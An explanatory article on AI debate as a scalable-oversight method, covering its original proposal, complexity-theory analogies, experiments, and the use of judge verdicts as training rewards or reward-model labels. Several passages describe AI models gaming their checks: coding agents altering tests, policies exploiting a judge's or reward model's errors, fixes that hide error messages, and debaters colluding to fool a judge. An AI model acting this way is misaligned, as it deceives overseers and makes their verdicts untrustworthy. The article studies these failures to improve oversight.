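# AI debate as a training signal or as a check on answers: what happens when judge verdicts are turned into rewards

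## What is an AI debate, and what can its verdict be used for?

An AI debate is a game in which two AI models argue about a question, or about a proposed answer to it, before a judge who is less capable than they are or has less information. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides who won, and the game is zero-sum. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and supported it with an analogy from complexity theory. They wanted a way for people to supervise models whose work is too hard for a person to check unaided, a problem now known as scalable oversight. Their hope depends on the empirical claim that it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie.

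### The rules of the game

In its simplest version a debate has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may coincide.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the transcript (the question, the answers and all the statements) and gives a verdict.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning, and only one can win, so the game is zero-sum.

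Irving and his co-authors illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who decided at that point would pick Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of objection and reply, rather than listing all the merits of both places, until it reaches a statement the judge can assess. A debater who changes answers halfway ("no, Hawaii!") has in effect conceded.

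The verdict can also be a number. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran a model judge eight times on each transcript and averaged the votes. If six of the eight votes went to the first debater, that debater received 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. The payoffs add up to one instead of zero, which doesn't change the incentives.

Most experiments use one of two forms of debate. In the first, two debaters defend rival answers. For example, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. One debater had to defend the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one, and they argued for three rounds.

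In the second form, a proposer writes an answer and a critic examines it. This suits open-ended work such as programming, where there is no short list of candidate answers to give the debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic could agree or disagree with the proposer, so both could win or both could lose, which departs from the zero-sum rule. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton's group, the critic got a higher reward the less the judge believed the answer, whether or not the answer was right.

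To test whether the opponent matters, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge, who in many versions may ask questions, decides whether to believe it. Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. How much a win over consultancy shows depends on the setup. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time, which they acknowledged probably makes consultancy easy to beat. They also ran "open" consultancy, in which the consultant picks its own side. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) added "double" consultancy, in which the judge reads speeches for both answers but neither speaker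 sees the other's, so any advantage debate has over this version must come from refutation.

The word "debate" has a second meaning in the literature on language models. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes "multi-agent debate", in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, moving towards a common answer. The copies have no judge to persuade and get no reward for winning. The paper reported large gains, for example from 67% to 82% on arithmetic problems. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) later found that most of the benefit comes from having several answers to count. With one small model, a plain majority vote among five copies averaged 77% over seven benchmarks, compared with 74% for the best variant with discussion and 72% for a single copy.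 In the paper's mathematical model of the process, discussion leaves the expected belief in the correct answer unchanged from round to round. These results are about models that confer, so they don't show whether an opponent with a reason to find fault can help a judge.

### How a verdict becomes training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, the output receives a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the "policy".

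Obtaining the reward is often the hard part. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a sample of outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgements. The reward model then scores the outputs that people don't have time to read. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human judgements with a model's. When outputs can be checked automatically, for example against the known answer to a maths problem, developers can use the result of the check as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Debate is meant for tasks that have no such check, but experimenters also test it on tasks that do, so that they can count how often the judge was wrong and see how well training on correct labels would have worked.

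In self-play, a model trains against a copy of itself, as the Go program AlphaZero did. For debate, this usually means one set of weights with two prompts, one for each role. Best-of-N samples N outputs, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. It doesn't change the weights, but it favours outputs the scorer rates highly, as training does, and takes less compute. The research group Arcadia Alignment therefore uses it as a trial run before training.

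All of these methods optimize a reward that is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which shares its title with the paper, gives the example of a coding agent that alters the tests it is supposed to pass. Exploiting a judge's errors in this way is called judge hacking. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning easily exploits language models that judge mathematics from a prompt alone.

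### One verdict, four uses

In an invented example, an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice, and a model proposes a fix: before charging, the program checks whether the order already has a payment. The reviewer can read code, but she has never worked on this system and cannot tell whether the fix will work. A critic objects that two requests arriving at the same instant could both find no payment and both charge the customer. The proposer answers that the database refuses a second payment for the same order number. The critic replies that the shop's app issues a new order number each time the customer presses the button. The reviewer can check this claim, and she finds that the critic is right about the app. She puts the probability that the fix works at 0.2, rather than zero, because there may be safeguards that neither side mentioned.

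She can use the 0.2 to reject the fix and stop there. In this use, debate is a check on an answer. The reviewer has seen all the arguments, and the debate leaves both models' weights unchanged. If her verdict is wrong, she only accepts one bad fix or rejects one good one. Khan's group used debate this way, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) later did the same with 507 human participants in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Neither team trained a debater on the verdicts it measured, although Khan's group used best-of-N to make its debaters more persuasive.

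Alternatively, the verdict can reward the debaters. The proposer receives 0.2 and the critic 0.8, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights for both roles. The next step repeats the process with a new bug. The judge still reads arguments at every step, and the critic's objections adapt as the proposer learns. Each role is trained to win before this particular judge, so training rewards being right only to the extent that the judge is hard to fool. After training, the arguments can be dropped. Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the proposer's first response at deployment, and the 2018 proposal likewise lets the game stop once the debaters have given their answers. The shop's programmers would receive a fix from the trained model without a debate about it.

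The reviewer cannot read a debate for every step of such a run, so a third use of her verdicts is to train a model to replace her. The developer collects some thousands of transcripts with her verdicts and trains the model, called a transcript judge, to predict the verdict from the whole transcript. Its input includes the exchange about order numbers that she read, and she now reads only a sample of the debates. The developer first optimises the transcript judge to agree with the reviewer, then optimises the debaters to win before the transcript judge. Irving and colleagues suggested this as a way to reduce the human time required. They expected the transcript judge to need less ability than the debaters, assuming that judging a debate is easier than conducting one, and proposed to test the transcript judge by showing the same debates to it and to a person.

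The last use also drops the transcript. The developer stores the bug report, the fix and the figure 0.2, and trains a reward model to predict the figure from the report and the fix alone. A policy that writes fixes is then optimised against this answer-only reward model, with no critic or judge in the loop. Debate has shaped the labels, but the policy maximises a prediction of how a debate about its fix would have ended. This is practical because scoring a fix takes one pass through one model, and the procedure fits developers' existing RLHF systems. However, the policy may start producing fixes with a kind of fault that no critic raised in the stored debates. The reward model would then have to detect the fault without a critic's help, which the reviewer could not do.

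### Better answers from a worse judge

The uses also differ in what counts as success. Judge accuracy is how often the verdict is correct. Proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is correct, regardless of the verdict, and it can fall while judge accuracy rises, or the reverse.

Suppose the proposer writes fixes for 100 bugs before debate training and again afterwards:

| | Before training | After training |
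|---|---|---|
| Correct fixes | 60 | 75 |
| Correct fixes that the judge accepts | 48 | 35 |
| Wrong fixes that the judge rejects | 32 of 40 | 20 of 25 |
| Proposer accuracy | 60% | 75% |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 55% |

In this case, the critic has learned to attack good fixes so forcefully that the judge rejects more of them. The proposer has still improved, because a correct fix remains more likely to be accepted than a wrong one. This benefits a developer who wants only the trained proposer, but a reviewer who relies on the verdicts is worse off, since she now rejects 40 good fixes instead of 12. Conversely, if the proposer starts writing plainly broken fixes, judge accuracy may rise towards 100% while the answers get worse.

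Many debate experiments report only judge accuracy. When answers are assigned, there is little else to report, because the experimenter chooses the answers and decides how many are wrong. Arcadia Alignment argues that proposer accuracy is what ultimately matters for debate as a training method. The proposer's win rate is no substitute for either measure. In the table, the proposer's wins fall from 56 to 40 as its work improves. When Arcadia Alignment applied best-of-N to programming problems with a judge and no critic, the proposer's win rate rose while its accuracy fell.

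Judge accuracy also counts two kinds of error equally, even though they do unequal harm once verdicts become rewards. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning in the policy, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. A judge that errs towards rejection may therefore be good enough for training but still be a nuisance as a check on answers.

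When a debate helps the judge, it is because the judge has read an attack on the answer and the reply to it. The dispute is over whether debate still helps once developers turn verdicts into rewards and repeatedly optimise a model against them, or whether it is safer to use verdicts only to decide on one answer at a time.

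## Was debate proposed as a way to train models or to check their answers?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. Early in their 2018 paper, they call alignment, the task of getting an AI system to do what people want, a "training-time problem", because a model's bad incentives will be hard to fix once training has produced them. When OpenAI, where they worked, announced the idea in May 2018, they described debate as a way to get a training signal for complex goals. In their proposal, developers can also add a check on answers after training the debaters.

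"AI safety via debate" starts from how hard a task is to supervise. If a person can do the task, a model can learn by imitating her. If she can't do it but can recognise a good result, such as a simulated robot's backflip, her judgement can serve as the reward. On harder tasks, the result may have a flaw too subtle for her to notice, so a developer could train a second model to point out flaws. But she may be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real, in which case a third model has to look for flaws in the criticism, and so on.

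In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving recalled that this growing stack of models had looked to him like "ridiculous epicycles" until the Go program AlphaGo appeared. AlphaGo searched possible continuations in both training and play, and it learned from the better signal the search produced. Irving realised that a model rewarded for finding flaws and a model rewarded for finding flaws in those flaws are playing a zero-sum game, and machine learning was getting very good at those.

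"AI safety via debate" mentions only two ways to use the debaters after training. The game can stop at their answers, or the debaters can first simulate debates to strengthen those answers. Irving said more in 2019, when an interviewer asked how alignment gained inside the game would carry over to other settings. He replied that he didn't intend to take the models out of the game. He said a developer with a new question could accept a trained debater's opening answer. For more confidence, she could run a thousand debates before a model of the human judge, much as a Go program plays out many games before it chooses a move. If the question was very important and she wanted to know the reasons, she could judge a few debates herself. He concluded, "At test time, we are also going to debate". He accepted that taking the opening answer would be the efficient choice for an autonomous agent, but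 he hoped people would use very capable systems for slower decisions that leave time for a minute of argument. All of these uses start from debaters already trained through debate.

### What training was supposed to produce

Irving and colleagues left the question of whether lying is harder than refuting a lie to be tested by experiment. If it is, they hoped that in every Nash equilibrium of the debate game, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as possible while looking for details the other had missed. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone. The researchers also hoped that self-play would get close to an equilibrium and stay there, and that debaters at equilibrium would be about as capable as models trained with no safety measures.

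The hopes about self-play and capability only make sense if debate is a training method. Whether self-play converges matters to a developer who trains on verdicts, but not to a reviewer who only needs two able debaters to check one answer. The paper offers no theory showing that it converges. It describes a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. A pool of opponents saved from earlier in training sometimes prevents such cycles.

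They also worried that a model might need extra capacity to play the debate game on top of knowing the answer. But they pointed out that training often relies on parts that the finished system doesn't use, such as a network that estimates how well the model is doing. They also thought that a model that has learned to anticipate objections may think better.

Each debater chooses which answer to argue for, and both may choose the same one, so "no one is forced to lie", as the researchers put it. In a courtroom, by contrast, counsel must defend whichever side they represent. The researchers chose this design because nobody can specify in advance what it would mean to reward a model for fooling the judge, and because they did not want to train models explicitly for deception.

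They conceded that training a model to be as convincing as possible still sounds dangerous. Rewarding both debaters when both are honest might make it safer, but that requires defining honesty in advance, which the method was meant to avoid. Debaters who share a reward could also collude on lies that sound consistent. The method therefore stayed adversarial and relied on each debater to expose the other.

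What a debater can learn from training also depends on whether it chooses its own answer. If it does, and wrong answers lose more debates than right ones, it will learn to give right answers. If the experimenter assigns the answer, the debater can only learn to argue for it better.

### How far a weak judge can reach

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to estimate how much debate could expand the range of questions a judge can decide. Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program, H, that reads a text and outputs "true" or "false". H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the text. The debaters have unlimited computing power. In the formulas below, q is the question, ∃x means "there is a statement x such that", and ∀y means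 "for every statement y".

| Statements the judge hears | What the verdict amounts to | Complexity class | Corresponding way to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x. H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-round game |
| n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) | ΣₙP | n-round game |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | The same formula, with more alternations for longer questions | PSPACE | Game of variable length |

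With no statements, the judge has to answer the question alone, so she can handle only problems that a fast program can solve, which form the class P. With one statement, a model proposes a solution and the judge checks it. She can then handle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. For example, a school timetable without clashes may be very hard to find, but it is quick to check.

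With two statements, Alice proposes x and Bob replies with y. Alice can be sure of winning only if some x beats every possible reply. Suppose a judge can say which of any two holiday destinations is better but can't look through thousands of them. If Alice names anything but the best one, Bob can name a better one and win, so she has to name the best. Each further statement moves the game up one level in what complexity theorists call the polynomial hierarchy.

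If the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, debate can solve the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. Complexity theorists generally expect PSPACE to be larger than NP, though nobody has proved that it is larger even than P.

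The paper's theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. The short proof uses a textbook result that any yes-or-no question in PSPACE can be rewritten as a formula of the kind in the last row, with a suitable H. The formula can then be read as a game in which Alice, who argues for "yes", picks a statement wherever the formula has "there is", and Bob, who argues for "no", picks one wherever it has "for every". At the end, the judge runs H once on all their statements.

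If the formula is true, Alice has an opening move that leaves her a good next move whatever Bob replies, and so on until H outputs "true". If the formula is false, Bob can answer each of Alice's moves with one that keeps the formula false, and H outputs "false". So if both sides play their best, the player defending the right answer always wins. The judge reads only one debate from an exponentially large tree of possible debates, but she learns something about the whole tree because both players chose their best move at every turn.

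### Counting primes by addition

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the problem of counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 64, and Alice says 19 when the correct answer is 18. She must then split the range into two halves and give a count for each, and the two counts must add up to 19. Because 19 is wrong, at least one of the two counts must also be wrong. Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left.

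| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 11 + 8 | 11 + 7 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 + 4 | 4 + 3 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 1 + 3 | 1 + 2 | 56–63 |
| 56–63 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 60–63 |
| 60–63 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 62–63 |
| 62–63 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 63 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 63 is prime. The judge notices that 63 is 7 times 9, so Bob wins. The judge has done six additions and one primality check, and never saw the column of true counts. If Alice had said 18, she could have given true counts at every step, and Bob would have lost no matter which halves he disputed.

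The judge's work grows very slowly. For the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits, she would need a hundred additions and one primality check. The best direct method the paper cites would take roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or a million billion.

The same method works for a long simulation. Alice states the result after all the steps and after half of them, and Bob says which half contains the error. They repeat this within that half until one step remains, which the judge can check. A simulation of a million steps takes about twenty rounds. The method fails if the simulation involves chance, because Alice could choose random events that make each step look plausible but the overall outcome very improbable. The authors had no natural protocol for that case.

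### Why the opponent has to be there, and has to be good

Without Bob, the judge of the prime debate would know only that 11 and 8 make 19. The additions come out right whether or not Alice is lying. The judge can learn something about the answer from them only because Bob chose which half to open. To choose well, he must know which count is false, so he has to be able to count primes about as well as Alice can.

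Suppose Bob picks halves at random. If Alice keeps her whole error in one half at each split, he has to guess right six times in a row, which has a 1 in 64 chance of happening. After a single wrong guess, Alice is defending a true count, so she wins. In the debate about numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, Bob would have to guess right a hundred times in a row.

Irving and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the complexity results "analogies only", since the theorem assumes judges that are limited but never make mistakes, and debaters with unlimited computing power. They also warn that if one debater is much stronger than the other, it may be able to tell lies the other can't refute. This is one reason they favour self-play, which keeps the two sides evenly matched. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving gave the example of a debate about whether black swans exist when there is exactly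 one in the world. The claim that none exist can be refuted in one short statement, but a debater too weak to find the swan will lose to it. Evenly matched debaters can still have this problem if neither can find the flaw, and later work on "obfuscated arguments" is about this case.

An able opponent can help the judge even by staying silent. "AI safety via debate" describes an informal game in which two people could see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge could not. Each debater could say anything but reveal only one pixel in the whole game. Suppose Alice claims that a pixel is green. If Bob knows that it isn't, he can reveal it and win, so if he leaves it hidden, he in effect admits she is right. The judge can then believe her without seeing the pixel, provided that Bob was there and wanted to win.

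Even perfect debaters may fail to lead the judge to the truth if the judge will hear only a limited number of arguments. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed a simplified game in which each argument reveals one true fact about the world and each debater gets N arguments. If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, the honest debater can reveal all of them alone, and the judge reaches the right answer. With N + 1 relevant facts, the debate can fail completely. For example, suppose the question is whether four switches are all on, the true answer is yes, and each debater may reveal three facts. The honest debater shows that three of the switches are on, and the opponent reveals only irrelevant facts. A judge who believes that switches are almost always off will still answer "no".

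The prime debate avoids this problem because Alice has to make claims about whole ranges of numbers, and each claim binds her later. The debaters in Kovařík and Carey's game can't make such claims. Kovařík and Carey suggest that high-level claims and commitments are critical for debate to succeed, so their result applies more to debates that only present evidence than to the game in the theorem.

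### An experiment without training

The paper's one machine-learning experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the four or six pixels that they took turns revealing. They could reveal only pixels belonging to the written digit, and couldn't lie about them. One debater always argued for the true digit, and the other for a false digit that it had to name beforehand. The debater whose digit got the higher score from the judge won.

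Irving and colleagues trained the judge in advance on randomly chosen pixels and then froze it. It recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels and 48.2% from four. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the test images with six pixels and on 85.2% with four. The researchers ran a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded, so the judge did not do better simply because it had to choose between two digits instead of ten.

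When the liar didn't have to commit to one wrong digit, it won if the judge picked any wrong digit, so it could adapt its lie as the pixels appeared. The honest debater's win rate then fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. This was still better than with random pixels, but by much less. The honest debater also did slightly better when it moved last. With six pixels and a committed liar, it won 90.4% of games when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first.

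The successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The authors suspect this happened because their rules didn't let debaters reveal blank parts of the image. The easiest way to prove that a 5 isn't an 8 would be to show the gap where the 8 has a line.

Nobody trained the debaters. Before each move, a search procedure tried out 10,000 ways in which the game might continue, asked the frozen judge to score the resulting pixels, and picked the move that had looked best. The debaters could thus consult the judge as often as they liked, on the very images used for the test. The authors present this as an idealised limit, in which debaters make no errors from generalising to new images. (Irving did speak of training the debaters when he described the experiment in 2019, but the paper is clear that they used search.)

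The experiment is good evidence that honesty usually wins this game with this judge when both sides play almost optimally, even if the liar can pick the most promising lie. The authors reason that a model trained to play optimally would therefore become honest. But they had not tested whether training would produce such play. The roles were also fixed in advance, so no debater had an answer of its own that could improve.

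### Why people still take debate for a checking method

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving described a next step for OpenAI's language work that would have been the shortest possible form of debate training. So far, one model had answered and a person had judged the answer. Next, the same model would write the answer and then a counterargument, with its reward reversed when it switched from one to the other. Readers of the 2018 paper could still come away thinking of debate as a way to check answers, because its experiment improved a fixed judge's accuracy and it proposed testing the game on people first, since language models could not yet hold a debate.

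Outside OpenAI, Kovařík and Carey described debate in 2019 as a way to help a human judge select a good answer, and they measured a debate's quality by the accuracy of the winning answer. They knew that the verdict also allocates reward, and they mention work by Kovařík from the same year that used debate to train an image classifier. But their measure applies equally well to debaters that are never trained on the result.

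In 2026, many people who followed AI safety still thought of debate as a way to check answers, and didn't realise it was originally proposed as a way to train models. The experiments they were likely to have read encouraged this view. Arcadia Alignment observed that year that most public empirical work tests whether debate helps a judge reach better verdicts, and that few experiments use debate as a reward. Testing verdicts is much cheaper, since anyone can prompt two existing models to argue, while training requires running many debates and updating the models after each batch.

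When Kenton and colleagues published their training results in 2026, they too explained why they hadn't simply run debates at inference time. To produce the best aligned model they could for a task, they wanted the strongest possible criticism of its answers during training. They also argued that checking may depend on training, because a verdict is informative only if both debaters are trying as hard as they can to win. Two models that are already misaligned might instead cooperate to fool the judge, and a developer who starts using debate only at that point has no reason to expect them to compete in earnest. Kenton and colleagues therefore recommend training models on debate first, while the models are not yet inclined to collude, and then sometimes running the full debate after deployment to catch bad behaviour.

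## What is lost when debate verdicts are compressed into a reward model?

Training an answer-only reward model on stored verdicts takes much less work than holding a live debate about every output, but the developer loses the critic. The judge reached good verdicts because a critic had pointed to the weak spot in the answer, and the reward model has to detect that weak spot without a critic's help. There is also no critic to point out new kinds of mistakes that the policy starts making once it trains against the reward model.

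### From an easy check to a hard prediction

In the notation of the PSPACE theorem, q is the question and H is a fast program that stands in for the judge. Let a be the proposer's answer and s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁ the statements that follow it. A transcript judge has to compute

H(q, a, s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁),

which is 1 if the proposer wins and 0 if the critic does. An answer-only reward model sees only q and a. If the critic speaks first and both sides play their best, the reward model has to predict

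V(q, a) = min over s₀, max over s₁, min over s₂, … of H(q, a, s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁).

The critic picks statements to minimize the result, and the proposer picks statements to maximize it. The transcript judge needs only the line of argument the debaters followed, while V depends on every line they could have followed.

In the debate about how many primes are below 64, the transcript judge just has to check a few sums and whether one number is prime. The answer-only reward model is given only the answer, 18 or 19. Bob can steer the debate to any of the 64 numbers, so to score 18 correctly, the model must in effect check that Alice could defend her answer at every one of them, which means counting the primes. For the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, the transcript judge still has little to check, but the answer-only model would have to cover all 2¹⁰⁰ numbers where the debate could end.

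Irving and colleagues expected a judge that reads the debate transcript to need less training data than the debaters, because they assumed judging a debate is easier than debating. That reasoning doesn't apply to a reward model that never sees the debate.

Complexity theory offers a way to describe how hard the prediction is. A trained network has a fixed size and does a fixed amount of work to score an answer, however much computing went into its training. The corresponding class, P/poly, contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve. Each input length can have its own circuit, no matter how hard that circuit is to find. If every problem in PSPACE had a polynomial-size, answer-only reward model that always predicted V correctly, scoring the answer "yes" would settle any yes-or-no question in PSPACE. All of PSPACE would then lie inside P/poly, which most complexity theorists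 think is false.

One reason for their doubt is that long debates would become pointless. Alice could give the whole network as her opening statement, and Bob would win if he could name a finished debate that it scores wrongly, or a position whose score doesn't fit the scores of the positions one move later. If every move is a single yes or no, the judge can check Bob's complaint by running the network at most three times. If there is no such error, the network's scores are correct for all finished debates, so they are also correct for the positions one move from the end, and so on back to the question. Two statements could then settle any question that a longer debate could, and PSPACE would shrink to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

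This argument rules out only a reward model that is always right about every problem in PSPACE. A developer needs one that is usually right about the answers her policy gives on her own tasks. For example, the number of primes below 2¹⁰⁰ has 29 digits, and a smooth formula called the logarithmic integral gets roughly the first half of those digits right. A reward model could learn something like this formula. If most of the wrong answers in the stored debates were off by a few percent, it would reject nearly all of them and score very well on a test set. But a policy trained against it would soon get the leading digits right every time, and all its answers would then receive the same high score, whether the last digits were right or wrong. In a live debate, an answer with only the last digit wrong still loses after a hundred rounds, provided that Bob can count the primes correctly.

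A stored verdict also contains much less information than a transcript. In the shop example, the answer-only reward model gets the number 0.2 without the exchange about order numbers that explains it. It could learn that the fix fails when order numbers change, but it could equally learn that checking for an earlier payment is bad, or that short fixes are bad. More examples would help the model narrow down the reason for common faults, but not for rare ones.

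### Optimisation finds the reward model's mistakes

A rare mistake in the reward model does little damage until somebody optimises against it. Suppose a policy writes bug fixes, and 1 in 200 hides the error message instead of fixing the error. The critics in the stored debates missed this trick in the few cases they saw, so the reward model always scores fixes that use it above all others. The reward model still looks fine on randomly chosen fixes, because so few of them contain the trick.

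Now the developer uses best-of-N. If any of the N fixes contains the trick, that fix wins, which happens with probability 1 − 0.995ᴺ. The last column of the table shows the results when a live debate about each fix replaces the reward model and the critic exposes the trick 90% of the time. A fix whose trick is exposed goes to the bottom of the ranking, while one whose trick is missed still goes to the top.

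| Fixes sampled (N) | Chance of picking the trick with the answer-only reward model | Chance with a live critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 39% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99% |

With a live critic, the developer can sample ten times as many fixes at the same risk, but the risk remains. Best-of-N picks the highest score, so it also selects for debates in which the critic failed.

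The developer could instead pick a fix with the reward model and then hold one debate about it. At N = 1,000, this debate would reject about 90% of the tricks, so she would rarely accept a bad fix. But she would almost never get a good one either, because the fix she picked would be a trick 99% of the time.

Reinforcement learning responds to the average reward, so a live critic can discourage a trick without exposing it every time. Suppose an honest fix earns 0.6 on average, an unexposed trick earns 1 and an exposed one earns 0. If the reward model always gives the trick 1, training makes it more common. A live critic that exposes the trick 90% of the time lowers its average reward to 0.1, so training makes it rarer. Honest fixes earn more on average as long as the critic exposes the trick more than 40% of the time. If the critic is also learning, its training rewards it for getting better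 at exposing the trick whenever the trick becomes common.

The critic might also find a false objection that persuades the judge to give good fixes a zero but doesn't work against fixes containing the trick. If the objection succeeds against half of the good fixes, their average falls to 0.3, which is still above the 0.1 for fixes with the trick. If it succeeds against more than five in six, their average falls below 0.1 and training favours the trick again. The main defence against this is the proposer's right to reply. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* suggests that having both sides in one transcript during training discourages them from exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Models trained as consultants, without an opponent, increasingly repeated themselves and used arguments that convinced the training judge but not other models.

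A live judge is not enough without a critic. Kenton and colleagues found that when a model judge scored answers without a critic, reward rose while accuracy fell, and that the judge stayed reliable for longer with a critic.

### What reward-model experiments have measured

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can be optimised against a learned reward before that reward becomes unreliable. They didn't use debates. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and called its score the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. Then they optimised GPT-3-type policies against the proxies and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

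The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept on rising. Gao and his co-authors described the curves with a distance d, which measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the original one. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) With the original policy's gold reward set to zero, the formulas are

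best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method of optimisation. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers fitted the best-of-N formula on data up to N = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the curve up to N = 60,000.

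The gold reward peaked higher with larger proxies and with proxies trained on more labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy of any size was hardly better than chance, which is discouraging if each label requires a whole debate. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early, so it didn't raise the gold reward obtainable at a given distance.

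Gao and his co-authors give two main explanations for the gap between the scores. If the proxy's errors are just random noise around the gold reward, optimisation partly selects outputs whose errors happen to raise their proxy score. Under their assumptions about the noise, this makes progress slower than the proxy suggests but can't make the gold reward fall. They attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data, where a rule the proxy has learned no longer holds. For instance, longer answers may be better up to a point, but the policy produces answers far longer than that. The trick in the invented example causes this kind of fall, while the missing digits in the prime example would only stop further progress.

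The experiment probably understates how much is lost when debate verdicts are compressed into a reward model. The gold model and the proxies had the same input, a prompt and a response, so a proxy could in principle have copied the gold model perfectly. A judge who reads a debate has information that an answer-only reward model never receives. Gao and his co-authors also left out labeling errors, but debate verdicts used as labels can be wrong. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could.

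*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results for these methods, with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward. This means a developer can't avoid the problem by training the policy directly on stored verdicts. How the damage depends on the number of labels is still unclear, so nobody can calculate how many stored debates would make a given amount of training safe. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao's group varied the size of the dataset but found no explicit law for it.

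### Is compression itself the problem?

A good objection to the argument so far is that the policy trained by debate also answers without a debate. It has compressed the results of many debates into its weights, and if a small network can't compute V, it can't reliably answer every PSPACE question either. So if compression alone made training fail, debate training would fail even with a live critic.

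The objection is right that the complexity argument applies equally to the policy and the reward model. Irving and his co-authors never expected a trained model to solve all of PSPACE. They hoped that only the models' capacity and the ability to train them would set the limit, "not the supervisory signal". When live debate trains a policy that is too small for the task, the policy loses reward for its wrong answers. But a reward model that is too small rewards some wrong answers, and training makes those more common. The policy's mistakes also do less harm because nothing is being optimised to exploit them. A reward model has to give sensible scores to whatever the policy may produce after thousands of updates, including outputs nobody had seen when the debates took place.

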